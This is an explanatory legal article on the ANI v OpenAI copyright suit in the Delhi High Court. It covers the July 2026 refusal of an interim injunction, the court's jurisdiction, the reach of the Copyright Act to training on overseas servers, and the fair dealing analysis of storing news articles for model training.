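# ANI v OpenAI: the Delhi High Court case on training ChatGPT with news articles

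## What is ANI suing OpenAI for, and where does the case stand?

In November 2024 the news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI, the US company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, for copyright infringement in the Delhi High Court. ANI alleges that OpenAI copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles in its answers. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI in India. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to restrain OpenAI while the suit continues. He held provisionally that Indian courts could hear the case, that ANI had not shown copying in ChatGPT's answers, and that an exception in Indian copyright law covered the training copies. Both companies have challenged parts of that ruling, and the court has yet to decide the suit itself.

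### The parties and the two claims

ANI sells news to other news organisations. CMS (2026), a law firm that tracks the case, counts more than 100 ANI bureaus in India and abroad. They supply wire copy to newspapers, magazines and websites, edited feeds to television channels and audio to radio stations. Because subscribers publish this material, an ANI article may appear on several newspapers' sites as well as on ANI's own site, aninews.in. OpenAI can therefore collect ANI's text without visiting ANI's site.

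The news agency Reuters, which owns 26% of ANI, has produced much of the reporting on the case, including the only published accounts of some court filings. *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (Reuters, 2026) repeats Reuters' statement that it is not involved in ANI's business practices or operations.

In the July ruling, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court divided ANI's case into two claims. The training claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying and storing ANI's articles to train its models. The output claim is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those articles. The claims require different evidence because a court can test the output claim by comparing answers with articles, while the training claim concerns what OpenAI did on its own servers before any user typed a question.

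According to Dawn, ANI also alleged in its court submission that OpenAI's services attributed fabricated news stories to the agency. Justice Bansal did not include this among the issues for the court to decide.

OpenAI pays some publishers, including the Financial Times and the Associated Press, to use their content. On 3 October 2024, ANI offered OpenAI a licence to its digital content for 7.5 million US dollars. They did not reach a deal, and ANI sued the next month. Its lawyer, Sidhant Kumar, told reporters that ANI was seeking initial damages of 20 million rupees, which Claims Journal (2024) converted to 236,910 dollars.

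According to Justice Bansal's order after the first hearing, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024), ANI also asked the Delhi High Court for two immediate orders before OpenAI had filed a reply. The first would stop OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or otherwise using ANI's works. The second would make OpenAI cut off ChatGPT's access to those works wherever ANI or its subscribers had published them. The judge made neither order that day and gave OpenAI four weeks to respond.

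OpenAI's senior counsel, Amit Sibal, told the judge that the company had put aninews.in on a blocklist in October 2024 to exclude it from future training. Blocking one domain does not cover copies of ANI's articles on subscribers' sites, which is why ANI's second request mattered. Sibal also argued that the court had no jurisdiction because OpenAI had no servers in India and did not train its models there. On the merits, Bar and Bench's *Can OpenAI use copyrighted data to train ChatGPT* summarises OpenAI's position that nobody can have a monopoly on facts and that a news site that objects can ask to be added to the blocklist.

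### How a language model uses text

Justice Bansal described the technology before discussing the law because the legal questions concern particular steps in it. A large language model is a computer system that predicts the next word in a text by using the preceding words to assign a probability to each word that might follow.

Developers start by collecting text. Automated programs (crawlers) copy pages from the public web, though website owners can signal that they do not want crawlers on their sites. Developers often take these pages from existing collections such as Common Crawl, and add other material under licence. They then filter the raw data, which runs to hundreds of billions of words, to remove unreliable, personal or harmful content.

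Software then splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each token a number. An embedding step converts each token into a vector, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. During training, the model predicts a word or sequence of words hidden from a passage. The training software repeatedly compares these predictions with the original text and adjusts the model to improve them. Developers then train the model on example instructions with correct responses so that it can answer questions, summarise or translate.

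The training claim is mainly about the first of these steps, when OpenAI copies and stores articles. Sibal accepted that training involves making a copy, but called it an intermediate step and said that the finished model has no access to the data. ANI regards the tokens and vectors made from the text as its articles in another form. OpenAI compares the stored vectors to a dictionary and says nobody could read an ANI story from them.

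ChatGPT's model builds an answer token by token from what it learned in training. ChatGPT can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches outside documents that match the user's question and bases the answer partly on them. ANI's wording could therefore reach a user either because the model retained the text from training closely enough to reproduce it, which is called memorisation, or because ChatGPT had just fetched the article from the web. An answer that closely matches an ANI report is poor evidence of memorisation unless ANI can rule out RAG.

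### The law in outline

Among other exclusive rights, India's Copyright Act, 1957 gives the owner of a literary work the right to reproduce it in any material form, including by storing it electronically (Section 14(a)(i)). Under Section 51, anyone who exercises one of the owner's exclusive rights without a licence infringes the copyright, and copying a substantial part of the work is enough. Copyright in a news article protects the way the journalist expressed the facts, but anyone may report the facts themselves.

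Section 52 lists acts that do not infringe. OpenAI relies on fair dealing, in Section 52(1)(a), which permits fair use of a work only for private or personal use, including research; for criticism or review; or for reporting current events. A defendant has to show that its purpose is on this list and that its use was fair. OpenAI invokes the first purpose, in Section 52(1)(a)(i).

The United States exception, fair use, has no such closed list, so an American court can consider any kind of use. It weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. An Indian court must first decide whether training a commercial chatbot counts as "private or personal use, including research". The two systems are closer on fairness, and OpenAI argued that Indian courts have already adapted the four American factors to assess it.

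The July ruling concerned only an interim injunction, a court order restraining a party until the suit is decided. A judge decides such an application on documents and arguments, without trial evidence, and so asks more limited questions. ANI had to show a prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound on a first view of the material. It also had to show that refusing the order would cause more hardship than granting it (the balance of convenience), and that without the order it would suffer harm that money could not later make good (irreparable injury). Justice Bansal treated the public interest as a fourth factor, with particular weight in intellectual property cases.

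### The four issues

At the first hearing, on 19 November 2024, Justice Bansal framed four issues:

1. Does OpenAI infringe ANI's copyright by storing its news material to train ChatGPT?
2. Does OpenAI infringe that copyright by using the material to generate answers for users?
3. Does OpenAI's use qualify as "fair use" under Section 52?
4. Can Indian courts hear the suit, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States?

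The third issue was framed using the American term "fair use". In the July ruling, the judge corrected this to "fair dealing", the term in the Indian statute. He also reordered the issues, taking jurisdiction first, because the other questions depended on it, and then the output claim. He decided the first and third issues together because fair dealing is OpenAI's defence to the complaint about storage.

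### The amici and the intervenors

Counsel told the judge at the first hearing that no Indian court had ruled on these questions. The judge appointed two amici curiae, independent experts who assist the court: Adarsh Ramanujan, an advocate, and Arul George Scaria, a law professor at the National Law School of India University. They gave conflicting advice on the training claim. Ramanujan thought that storing ANI's articles was prima facie infringement. Scaria argued that OpenAI used the articles only to extract patterns of language, and that this was not infringement.

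Six outside bodies also applied to intervene. On 28 January 2025, in *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2025), Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court said that any intervenors would argue only the legal issues and would not expand the suit. The court is not deciding whether OpenAI copied their works, and none of them became a co-plaintiff, though newspapers often described them as joining the lawsuit.

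Three intervenors represent copyright owners and broadly support ANI:

- **The Federation of Indian Publishers** represents book publishers. Kalra, Chaturvedi and Vengattil (2025), in *Exclusive-OpenAI faces new copyright case, from global publishers in India*, name Bloomsbury, Penguin Random House, Cambridge University Press and Pan Macmillan among its members, along with the Indian houses Rupa Publications and S. Chand. The federation's general secretary, Pranav Gupta, said that OpenAI should take licences or else delete the datasets.
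- **The Digital News Publishers Association (DNPA)** represents about 20 news companies. It applied together with the digital businesses of the Indian Express, the Hindustan Times and NDTV. Kalra, Chaturvedi and Paramasivam (2025), in *OpenAI to face Indian news firms of Ambani, Adani in copyright battle*, list Network18, Dainik Bhaskar, Zee News, the India Today Group and The Hindu among the other members. The Times of India belongs to the association but stayed out of the challenge.
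- **The Indian Music Industry** represents record labels. Two of them, T-Series and Saregama, applied alongside it, according to Reuters' *Bollywood music labels seek to challenge OpenAI in India copyright lawsuit* (2025), and the group says that it also represents Sony Music and Warner Music. Its members worry about sound recordings, lyrics and compositions, none of which ANI's suit concerns.

The other three broadly support OpenAI. Flux Labs AI, the only one with its own AI product, is an Indian start-up that uses generative AI and runs a shopping platform called Zoop. IGAP Project is a think tank on law, policy and emerging technologies, and the Broadband India Forum is a policy forum and think tank.

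### Chronology and current position

- **19 November 2024:** Justice Bansal holds the first hearing, frames the four issues and appoints the amici.
- **21 February 2025:** Oral arguments begin. They take up 21 hearing dates over the next 13 months.
- **4 July 2025:** The judge allows all six interventions.
- **27 March 2026:** Arguments end and the judge reserves judgment.
- **24 July 2026:** He refuses the interim injunction in a ruling of 135 pages.
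- **8 September 2026:** ANI appeals against the refusal, as Thapliyal reported in *ANI Moves Delhi High Court Against Rejection Of Interim Relief* (2026).
- **21 November 2026:** OpenAI challenges the finding that Indian copyright law can reach training on its servers abroad.

ANI's appeal went to a Division Bench, two High Court judges who together hear appeals against a single judge's decisions. On 15 September, Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora asked OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December 2026, according to *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026).

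The suit continues whatever the Division Bench decides about the interim ruling. Justice Bansal wrote that his observations served only to decide the injunction application and would have "no bearing on the final outcome of the suit". ANI can still try to prove both claims at trial and recover damages. It has applied for discovery and production of documents to obtain evidence that OpenAI holds. Some technical questions may have to wait for that evidence. Ramanujan advised that only a trial could settle whether turning articles into tokens and vectors is itself an infringement.

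## Does Indian copyright law reach AI training done on servers abroad?

Indian copyright law does, provisionally, reach AI training done on servers abroad. In July 2026 Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court held that the court could hear ANI's suit, and that OpenAI's use of US servers did not take the training claim outside India's Copyright Act. The first holding concerns jurisdiction, which is the court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant. The second concerns territorial reach, or whether a statute covers an act done in a particular place. A court can have jurisdiction over a company and still find that Indian copyright law does not apply to what the company did abroad. The judge's reasons for accepting jurisdiction are hard to dispute, but his reasons on reach are weaker, and OpenAI has challenged them.

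### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI objected at the first hearing that its servers and training were outside India. According to the Internet Governance Project's *The Significance of ANI versus OpenAI* (2024), it also said it had no offices there. In its written defence, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, OpenAI said it neither owned nor leased the servers holding the training data. It also said ANI had combined several causes of action, some of which were not "commercial disputes" that the court's Commercial Division could hear. Justice Bansal did not address either point in his findings on jurisdiction.

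In oral argument, OpenAI relied mainly on the limits of the Copyright Act, arguing that it could not have infringed copyright in India, according to Bar and Bench's *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply*.

OpenAI's senior counsel, Amit Sibal, argued that ANI had to establish jurisdiction separately for its claims about ChatGPT's training and its output, because each had its own cause of action, meaning the facts that entitle someone to sue. ANI had received ChatGPT's answers in India, but Sibal said it was undisputed that the training had happened abroad. He argued that even if the Delhi court could hear the output claim, that would not give it jurisdiction over the training claim. He also argued that the Copyright Act could not provide that jurisdiction. Section 1(2) confines the Act to India, and he read Section 62, which governs where copyright owners may sue,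 as subject to that limit.

OpenAI also objected to the output claim on contractual grounds. Anyone who uses ChatGPT accepts terms of use that give jurisdiction to the courts of San Francisco, and ANI had used ChatGPT to obtain the answers it complained about.

### ANI's reply

In most Indian civil suits, Section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure, 1908 requires a plaintiff to sue where the defendant lives or does business, or where at least part of the cause of action arose. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act also lets copyright owners sue where they themselves live or do business. ANI has its registered office in Delhi, so its counsel, Sidhant Kumar, argued that the location of OpenAI's servers made no difference.

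Kumar said ANI also satisfied Section 20, since OpenAI ran an interactive website, collected subscription fees from users in Delhi and advertised to people there. He rejected the San Francisco clause, arguing that copyright infringement does not depend on a contract between OpenAI and its users. He added that a contract cannot waive the remedies the Act gives copyright owners.

The intervenors on ANI's side supported both routes:

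- The Federation of Indian Publishers cited *Exphar SA v Eupharma Laboratories*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision, to show that Parliament meant Section 62 to add to Section 20.
- The Digital News Publishers Association said that OpenAI had copied works first published in India and used them to attract Indian users, so part of the cause of action arose there.
- The Indian Music Industry relied on OpenAI's paying subscribers in Delhi. It cited *Banyan Tree Holding v A. Murali Krishna Reddy*, a 2009 Delhi High Court decision that asks whether an online business deliberately sought customers in the court's territory.

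Sibal answered that the *Banyan Tree* test could not give the court power over events outside India. Most of these arguments, including those based on ANI's office and OpenAI's subscribers, are reasons why a Delhi court may hear the dispute, not why an Indian statute covers a copy made in the United States.

### Where the amici disagreed

Both amici told the judge that the court could hear the suit because ANI's principal office was in Delhi, which was all Section 62(2) required. Arul George Scaria added that OpenAI also met the test in Section 20 by offering its service to users in Delhi.

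They disagreed about the reach of the Act. Adarsh Ramanujan urged the judge to look at training as a whole process. He argued that OpenAI had to access an article in India and transmit it out of the country before storing it abroad, so part of the training takes place in India even though OpenAI's computers are elsewhere.

Scaria agreed with OpenAI that the entire training process took place abroad, and that accessing data from India did not bring the training under the Indian Act. He cited *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English suit by a picture agency against the developer of an image generator. Getty dropped its training claim because the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. The case is weak authority because the court did not rule on that claim, but it suggests that Getty saw the location of the training as a serious obstacle.

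### Why the court could hear the suit

Justice Bansal held that the court had jurisdiction under both Section 62(2) and Section 20. He relied on three undisputed facts that did not depend on where the servers were. ANI had its registered office and principal place of business in Delhi. OpenAI offered its services to users across India, including Delhi. ChatGPT had generated the answers ANI complained about in response to prompts that ANI entered in Delhi. He did not discuss the San Francisco clause.

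*ANI v. OpenAI*, a post on the intellectual property blog SpicyIP, accepts the result under Section 62(2) as fairly obvious but criticises the brief reasoning on Section 20. ANI itself typed the prompts. If that places part of the cause of action in Delhi, a claimant could create jurisdiction in almost any Indian city by prompting ChatGPT there, and so choose the court it expected to favour it. The criticism matters more for future cases than for this one, because ANI's Delhi office is enough by itself to give the court jurisdiction.

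### Why the Act could apply to the training

The judge accepted that the Copyright Act has no force outside India. He avoided the problem by describing OpenAI's storage of articles on US servers as "a terminal step in the chain of events". The chain began when OpenAI accessed the works from India and continued when it transmitted them abroad. He wrote that nothing in the Act required him to examine only the last step. If he did, infringers could evade Indian law by moving that step to another country.

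This reasoning requires an act in India that counts as part of an infringement, and it is doubtful that access does. Section 14 gives the owner exclusive rights over acts such as reproducing the work, storing it electronically, communicating it to the public, translating it and adapting it, but not over reading or accessing it.

The technical steps do not help ANI much either. When a crawler requests a page, the website's server sends it and the crawler's operator stores a copy. If ANI's server is in India, ANI's site sends the page from India, as it does for any reader, but OpenAI makes its stored copy abroad. Computers may make momentary copies along the way, but Section 52(1)(b) exempts transient storage that is purely part of the technical process of transmission.

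SpicyIP also questions the first step in the chain, because OpenAI accessed the works online and not "from India". A website may deliver its pages from servers in several countries. OpenAI may also have taken the articles from subscribers' sites, or from a collection that someone else compiled, such as Common Crawl. Justice Bansal made no finding about which of these sources OpenAI used for ANI's articles. Evidence of the source could matter at trial if the Act's application depends on access from India.

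His concern about evasion is more persuasive. Under OpenAI's reading, a company could collect the articles on every Indian news site, train a chatbot on them and sell it to Indian users without the Act applying to the copies. US law would still govern copying in the United States, and international treaties require American courts to protect Indian works. However, ANI would have to sue in a foreign court, where OpenAI could invoke the broader fair use exception.

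#### The two Delhi precedents

Justice Bansal supported his view with two earlier decisions of the Delhi High Court. One was *Blueberry Books v Google India* (2016), in which Amazon argued that any infringement took place only in the United States. Amazon said it restricted downloads and that customers had made only 33, for a small sum. The Division Bench rejected the argument because the other side disputed those facts, and accepting them before trial would have given too much weight to Amazon's pleadings.

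That ruling concerned disputed facts. Nothing in the passage Justice Bansal quoted extends the Act to copying that both sides agree took place abroad, and OpenAI says ANI does not dispute where the training happened. The judge wrote that OpenAI relied on the case, but in his own summary of the arguments, Scaria relied on it and OpenAI called that reliance misplaced.

In *Neetu Singh v Telegram* (2022), the copyright owners of course materials sued over copies circulating on Telegram, a messaging service whose servers were in Singapore. The court said that Telegram's choice of server location could not leave the owners without a remedy in India. It added that in an age of cloud computing, "conventional concepts of territoriality cannot be strictly applied".

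Justice Bansal considered this reasoning "fully applicable" to OpenAI, but noted that the material in *Neetu Singh* had circulated within the Delhi court's territory. That difference matters because Telegram's users were sharing infringing copies in India, whereas OpenAI keeps its training copies on its own servers. SpicyIP points out that *Neetu Singh* also concerned a narrower order, which required Telegram to disclose the alleged infringers' subscriber information. The court did not have to decide whether the Act applied to infringements committed abroad. A single judge decided *Neetu Singh*, so it does not bind the Division Bench hearing the appeal.

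#### The link to ChatGPT's answers

The judge's last reason was that he could not entirely separate the training claim from the output claim, because ChatGPT's answers depend on the training of its model and users receive those answers in India. He therefore rejected Sibal's request to treat the claims as two causes of action.

The connection between ANI's complaints about training copies and ChatGPT's answers is a better argument for the Delhi court's jurisdiction than for applying the Indian Copyright Act to training abroad. It makes practical sense for one court to hear both complaints against the same company, and a court usually decides whether it can hear a suit based on what the plaintiff alleges. But hearing the claims together does not change where OpenAI made the training copies. If an answer in Delhi infringed copyright, the Act would apply to that answer, but ANI would still have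 to show why it also applied to a copy made in the United States.

Later in the same ruling, Justice Bansal also found that ANI had not shown that the disputed answers came from training. Training shapes every answer that ChatGPT writes, so the claims are connected in a general sense. But ANI's examples did not establish that OpenAI had copied an ANI article abroad and ChatGPT had then reproduced it for a user in India.

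Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court concluded only that "it cannot be said at this stage" that the training claim would involve applying the Copyright Act outside India. In *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), the law firm AZB & Partners reads this as leaving open for trial whether the Act governs all aspects of overseas training.

### OpenAI's challenge and its consequences for publishers

OpenAI asked the High Court on 21 November 2026 to overturn the finding on the Copyright Act's territorial reach. It argues that accessing an article is not in itself an infringement, and that the Act cannot govern what happens on foreign servers. In the filing, which Reuters reported, OpenAI said the training claim "admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India". ANI replied that Indian law applies because the training begins with taking articles from its website in India.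 The court listed the appeal for hearing on 5 December 2026.

OpenAI has a reason to argue that the Act does not cover training done abroad, even though it won in July. It currently avoids an injunction over the training copies because the judge held that they were fair dealing, and ANI is appealing that ruling. If the Act does not apply to the copies, OpenAI will not need the fair dealing exception.

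If OpenAI wins, Indian publishers might be unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts, Reuters noted. They could still sue in India over training on servers there, and over answers that reproduced their articles, since users receive those answers in India. They would probably have to sue in the United States over copies made there, which would be expensive for a small newspaper. The Act would still apply to Indian developers that train at home, but not to foreign competitors that train abroad on the same articles.

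If the finding in ANI's favour stands, Indian publishers will be able to bring training claims against foreign AI companies in Indian courts. That would strengthen their position in licensing negotiations, but to win payment or an injunction in court, they would still have to show that the training infringed their copyright and overcome the fair dealing defence.

The Division Bench could also leave the matter for trial because there is little evidence about how OpenAI obtained ANI's articles. Publishers could then keep filing training claims in India, but they would not know whether the Act applied until a court had examined that evidence.

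## Is copying news articles to train a model fair dealing?

Justice Bansal provisionally held that it is. In the July ruling, he agreed with ANI that storing articles to train a model is reproduction, which the Copyright Act reserves to the copyright owner. But he found that OpenAI's storage was fair dealing under Section 52(1)(a)(i) and so did not infringe. He has good reasons for allowing commercial use. His reading of the word "private" is easier to challenge, and his finding that ANI suffered no market harm depends heavily on evidence that ANI did not supply. ANI has appealed.

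### Why storing an article is reproduction

In 1994, Parliament added electronic storage to the reproduction right in Section 14(a)(i). OpenAI's side argued for reading this addition narrowly. Flux Labs AI argued that merely storing a work does not infringe, and Arul George Scaria, one of the two amici, said that copyright owners have no separate right over storage. OpenAI said that it kept the articles only to extract "non-expressive" elements such as grammar and syntax, and that the copies were not for people to read.

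Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court rejected these arguments. Section 14(a)(i) does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage, and a person's reason for storing a work does not affect whether they infringe under Section 51. Even if OpenAI deleted the articles after training, it had still stored them. If this finding stands, a developer that stores Indian articles without a licence will need to rely on an exception wherever the Act applies.

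ANI did not have to prove that OpenAI had trained on a particular article. Its examples were all published after the models' training cut-off dates, and the judge said they gave no factual basis for finding infringement. He considered fair dealing anyway because OpenAI had admitted in its written submissions that it stored ANI's works at least temporarily.

Section 14 grants its rights "subject to the provisions of this Act", including Section 52. OpenAI therefore had to show that training its commercial model counted as "private or personal use, including research".

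### The arguments about the exception

ANI said OpenAI copied its articles to make money, which was neither private use nor research. The Digital News Publishers Association argued that the exception was for an individual researcher or student, not for a company whose purpose was to supply information to the public. The Indian Music Industry argued that the words "including research" covered only private research. The Federation of Indian Publishers added that courts cannot add to the list in Section 52 because the word "namely" introduces it.

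OpenAI replied that its use was private because it kept the training data to itself, and that "private" would add nothing to "personal" if only individuals could rely on the exception. IGAP Project, the think tank supporting OpenAI, argued that Parliament expects courts to apply its words to later inventions, so "research" could include machine learning.

Scaria agreed with OpenAI. He said that training gives no outsider access to the articles and that its main aim is to promote research. He also warned that having to get a licence from every copyright holder would hold back small Indian developers. Adarsh Ramanujan, the other amicus, thought the exception was for individuals without a commercial motive. He said OpenAI's training process might be private, but its use of the articles was not, because training produces answers for the public.

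Much of the dispute depends on Ramanujan's distinction. The use looks private if a court considers only what happens to the copies, but much less private if it also considers the product OpenAI makes from them.

### How broadly to read Section 52

ANI wanted Section 52 read narrowly because it saw the section as an exception to the owner's rights. Justice Bansal preferred a liberal reading and concluded that the section sets out the rights of users, so courts must not interpret it restrictively. He followed *Narendera Publishing* (2008), a Delhi High Court decision on study guides, and *CCH Canadian v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which the Supreme Court of Canada called fair dealing a "user's right".

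SpicyIP welcomes this as an advance on earlier Indian judgments, which had defended the section mainly as protecting free expression. Michael Geist's *From CCH to ChatGPT* (2026), a commentary by a Canadian law professor, attributes the fair dealing finding largely to *CCH*. Geist also notes that India had already borrowed from *CCH* in 2008, when it adopted the Canadian test of originality.

Indian precedent is less clear than the judge's conclusion suggests. In *Syndicate of the Press of the University of Cambridge v B.D. Bhandari* (2011), the appeal from *Narendera Publishing*, the Division Bench wrote that "all the cases of fair dealing are infringements" which the law then examines on other principles. That is closer to ANI's view. But in *Rameshwari Photocopy Services* (2016), a case about university photocopying, counsel on both sides agreed that Section 52 was not an exception to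 Section 51. Either way, reading Section 52 liberally does not add purposes to its list.

### The purpose test

#### Commercial use

Several clauses of Section 52 apply only to non-commercial activity, including those on copying computer programs for personal use and on copying by public libraries. Section 52(1)(a) has no such restriction, and Justice Bansal inferred that Parliament had left it out deliberately. He pointed out that the other purposes in Section 52(1)(a) often involve paid work, as when a critic earns a fee for a book review or a news agency reports current events for profit.

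ANI cited two decisions against this view. In *Rupendra Kashyap v Jiwan Publishing House* (1996), a publisher sold past examination papers and argued that students would use them for study. In *TIPS Industries v Wynk Music* (2019), a streaming service relied on its customers' private listening. The judge distinguished both cases because the defendants had supplied the works to other people and relied on those people's purposes. OpenAI relied on its own use and did not give the training data to anyone.

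That distinction is persuasive, and it is consistent with *CCH*, where the Canadian court held that lawyers who research for paying clients are still doing research. SpicyIP considers the Delhi ruling more generous than American law on this point, because American courts weigh whether a use is commercial under the first fair use factor. Justice Bansal does take commercial interests into account later, when he asks whether OpenAI's use harms ANI's business.

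*CCH* is less helpful on the word "private". The Canadian court said research need not be private, but the provision it was interpreting lists "research" separately from "private study". The judge treated that provision as equivalent to India's, but the Indian wording has differed since 1994, when Parliament changed "research or private study" to "private use, including research".

#### "Private" use by a company

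Parliament added "personal" to the clause in 2012, alongside "private". Justice Bansal reasoned that the two words must have different meanings, or one of them would be redundant. "Personal" may refer only to individuals, but dictionary definitions of "private" include groups and companies. He said OpenAI stored the articles in a closed space that only its models could access.

Ramanujan thought the two words should take their meaning from each other. Statutes sometimes use overlapping terms, so Justice Bansal's argument from redundancy is not conclusive. His main Indian authority, *Academy of General Education v B. Malini Mallya* (2009), does not settle the point either. In that case, the Supreme Court considered an injunction against an institution's performance of a ballet. Justice Bansal said it held that a performance at an educational institution was private use, but in the passage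 he quoted, the court said only that the injunction would not apply if a performance came within the fair dealing clause. Ramanujan had warned that the court made these remarks without properly considering the question.

The judge's approach could also make the exception very wide. If a use is private whenever outsiders cannot see the copies, a company could claim that almost all its internal copying was private. Only the fairness test would then limit the exception. ANI argues on appeal that the ruling extends "private or personal use" beyond what Parliament wrote, Srivastava reported.

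A reasonable reply to both ANI and Ramanujan is that people often keep research material private and publish what they produce from it. Justice Bansal gave the examples of an academic writing a book and a chemist developing a drug. A historian's notes do not stop being research because she sells her book. But the historian is an individual, so the example does not show that "private" includes companies.

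#### "Research" by a machine

The Act does not define "research", so the judge again used dictionaries, as the Madras High Court had done in *Blackwood v A.N. Parasuraman* (1958). One dictionary defined it as a careful investigation intended to add to human knowledge. The judge described training as analysis of stored text that generates new knowledge and advances AI systems.

Justice Bansal extended the word to machines through "updating construction", a rule under which courts read an old statute in light of later technology. His example was *State v S.J. Choudhary* (1996), in which the Supreme Court read "science" broadly to allow expert evidence on typewriting under an 1872 law that did not mention typewriters. He added that if an AI system replaced a human teacher, it would be "regressive" to deny the system the copyright exception for teaching.

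ANI objected that OpenAI merely copied its expression and generated answers without any creative input. The typewriter case also doesn't settle the question, because it concerned whether an expert may give evidence, not whether a company may copy someone's work without paying. But the judge did not need to treat the model as a researcher. He noted that people direct this research and benefit from it, and OpenAI's engineers plainly study how models learn. ANI's better argument is that building a commercial product goes beyond research, although the same could be said of the chemist developing a drug.

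#### The "non-infringing copy" argument

In 2012, Parliament added an Explanation to Section 52(1)(a) that permits electronic storage for the listed purposes. It also covers the "incidental storage of any computer programme which is not itself an infringing copy". ANI argued that the last phrase, "which is not itself an infringing copy", applies to every stored work, and that OpenAI's unlicensed copies failed this condition. It pointed out that the main clause already excludes computer programs, so a condition limited to programs would make little sense.

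OpenAI argued that the commas limited the condition to programs, and Justice Bansal agreed. He said the Explanation deals with programs whose storage is incidental to storing another work. Where other clauses require a lawful copy, the requirement is express. He also thought ANI's reading would produce an odd result, since a researcher could photocopy a library page but not scan it for the same purpose.

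SpicyIP supports this conclusion because requiring lawful access would make people pay for a work before they could rely on fair dealing. That would particularly affect students and researchers whose sources are behind paywalls.

The judge did not have to decide how far this principle goes, because ANI did not allege that OpenAI had used pirated copies or broken through a paywall. He recorded as undisputed that the material was freely available on ANI's website. He noted that in *Bartz v Anthropic*, a suit by book authors against another AI developer, the American court had treated scanning lawfully acquired books as fair use, but not copying books from pirate collections. His reading of the Explanation might help a developer that had used pirated works, but he did not decide whether such use would be fair.

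### The fairness test

Indian courts have assessed fairness in several ways. In *Blackwood*, the Madras High Court looked at the quantity and quality of what the defendant had taken. In *ESPN Star Sports v Global Broadcast News* (2008), the Delhi High Court noted an English test that considers commercial competition, whether the work is already public, and how much the defendant took. Having found no settled test, Justice Bansal asked three questions of his own:

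- Did OpenAI use ANI's works only for training?
- Would that use compete with ANI or damage its legitimate interests?
- Do ChatGPT's functions serve the public interest?

He said these were broadly in line with Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty. The article allows exceptions in special cases, provided they do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

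ANI says in its appeal that India has fair dealing, not fair use. This criticism of the ruling is only partly right. The judge checked OpenAI's purpose against the closed list before he considered fairness, and, as Michael Geist observes, he adopted neither the four American factors nor the six in *CCH*. But according to SpicyIP, his questions mix the first and fourth American factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. He also relied on American decisions about "transformative" use, meaning use with a new purpose, after noting that the Division Bench in *Rameshwari* had given American fair use decisions no persuasive value. However, courts had already brought the idea of transformative use into Indian law in *Narendera Publishing* and *B.D. Bhandari*, though both cases were about study guides.

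More seriously, Justice Bansal did not consider how much OpenAI copied, which both *Blackwood* and the English test would have required. OpenAI's training process uses whole articles, and the Indian Music Industry argued that wholesale copying could not be fair. OpenAI could answer with *Narendera Publishing*, where the court said that copying an entire work might not matter if the new use was transformative. Justice Bansal quoted that passage but did not apply it to the amount copied from ANI.

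#### Use limited to training

The judge found that OpenAI stored the articles only for training. He relied on OpenAI documents stating that its models learn to generate new responses and not to reproduce their training material. ANI had given him no example of another use and had not established memorisation. The finding rested largely on OpenAI's own account, which was enough for an interim decision, but ANI could challenge it at trial with evidence from the company's internal records.

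#### Economic damage to ANI

ANI earns money from subscriptions, licences and advertising. It said ChatGPT served as an alternative to its publications. Justice Bansal found that the two businesses differed because ANI reports and syndicates news, while ChatGPT performs many tasks and, when asked about news, gives summaries or snippets with a reference to the source. He did not regard ChatGPT's answers as substitutes for ANI's articles.

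He cited three American cases in support:

- In *Bartz*, the court compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Copyright law does not protect authors from competition by the new works that result.
- In *Kadrey v Meta Platforms*, another suit by authors, the court found that training had a different purpose from the books, because people use a model for tasks such as editing and translation.
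- In *Authors Guild v Google* (2015), an appeal court held that Google's commercial motive did not prevent fair use when it scanned books and displayed searchable snippets that did not replace them.

These cases are more useful for disputes about books than for disputes about news. A reader who wants a novel still has to read it, but someone who wants the main facts of a news story may be satisfied with ChatGPT's summary. The Digital News Publishers Association made a related point, citing passages in *Kadrey* about the effect of training on the market for news. But copyright does not protect facts, so ANI cannot attribute every lost reader to infringement.

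ANI's lack of evidence was the strongest support for the judge's finding. ANI claimed losses but produced nothing to show that its market share or subscription revenue had fallen. A trial could end differently if ANI brought figures on cancelled subscriptions or lost traffic and linked them to OpenAI's use of its work.

ANI's appeal also raises the loss of fees for training licences, a harm that the judge did not consider under this question. According to Srivastava, ANI points to OpenAI's deals with publishers such as the Financial Times and asks what those licences are for if training is already fair dealing. ANI says a fairness analysis should take account of the market for these licences.

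Licences do not prove that OpenAI needs them for training, because a publisher may also be selling access to its archive or permission to display articles in answers. Counting lost training fees as harm also risks circular reasoning, since a publisher loses a fee only if it was entitled to charge one. But the judge had invoked the Berne Convention's concern for a work's "normal exploitation". If news agencies now regularly sell training rights, he needed to explain why those sales were not part of normal exploitation.

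Later, when weighing the injunction, Justice Bansal said that a developer could not economically build a large language model if it had to license its training data from multiple sources. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, contrasts this with a government paper on licensing. The judge's point about the total cost to developers does not answer ANI's complaint that OpenAI pays some publishers but not others.

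#### Public interest

The judge said that ChatGPT helps people find information, translate, write software and do research, and that it supports education and people with disabilities. He thought these benefits advanced the Act's wider aim of spreading knowledge.

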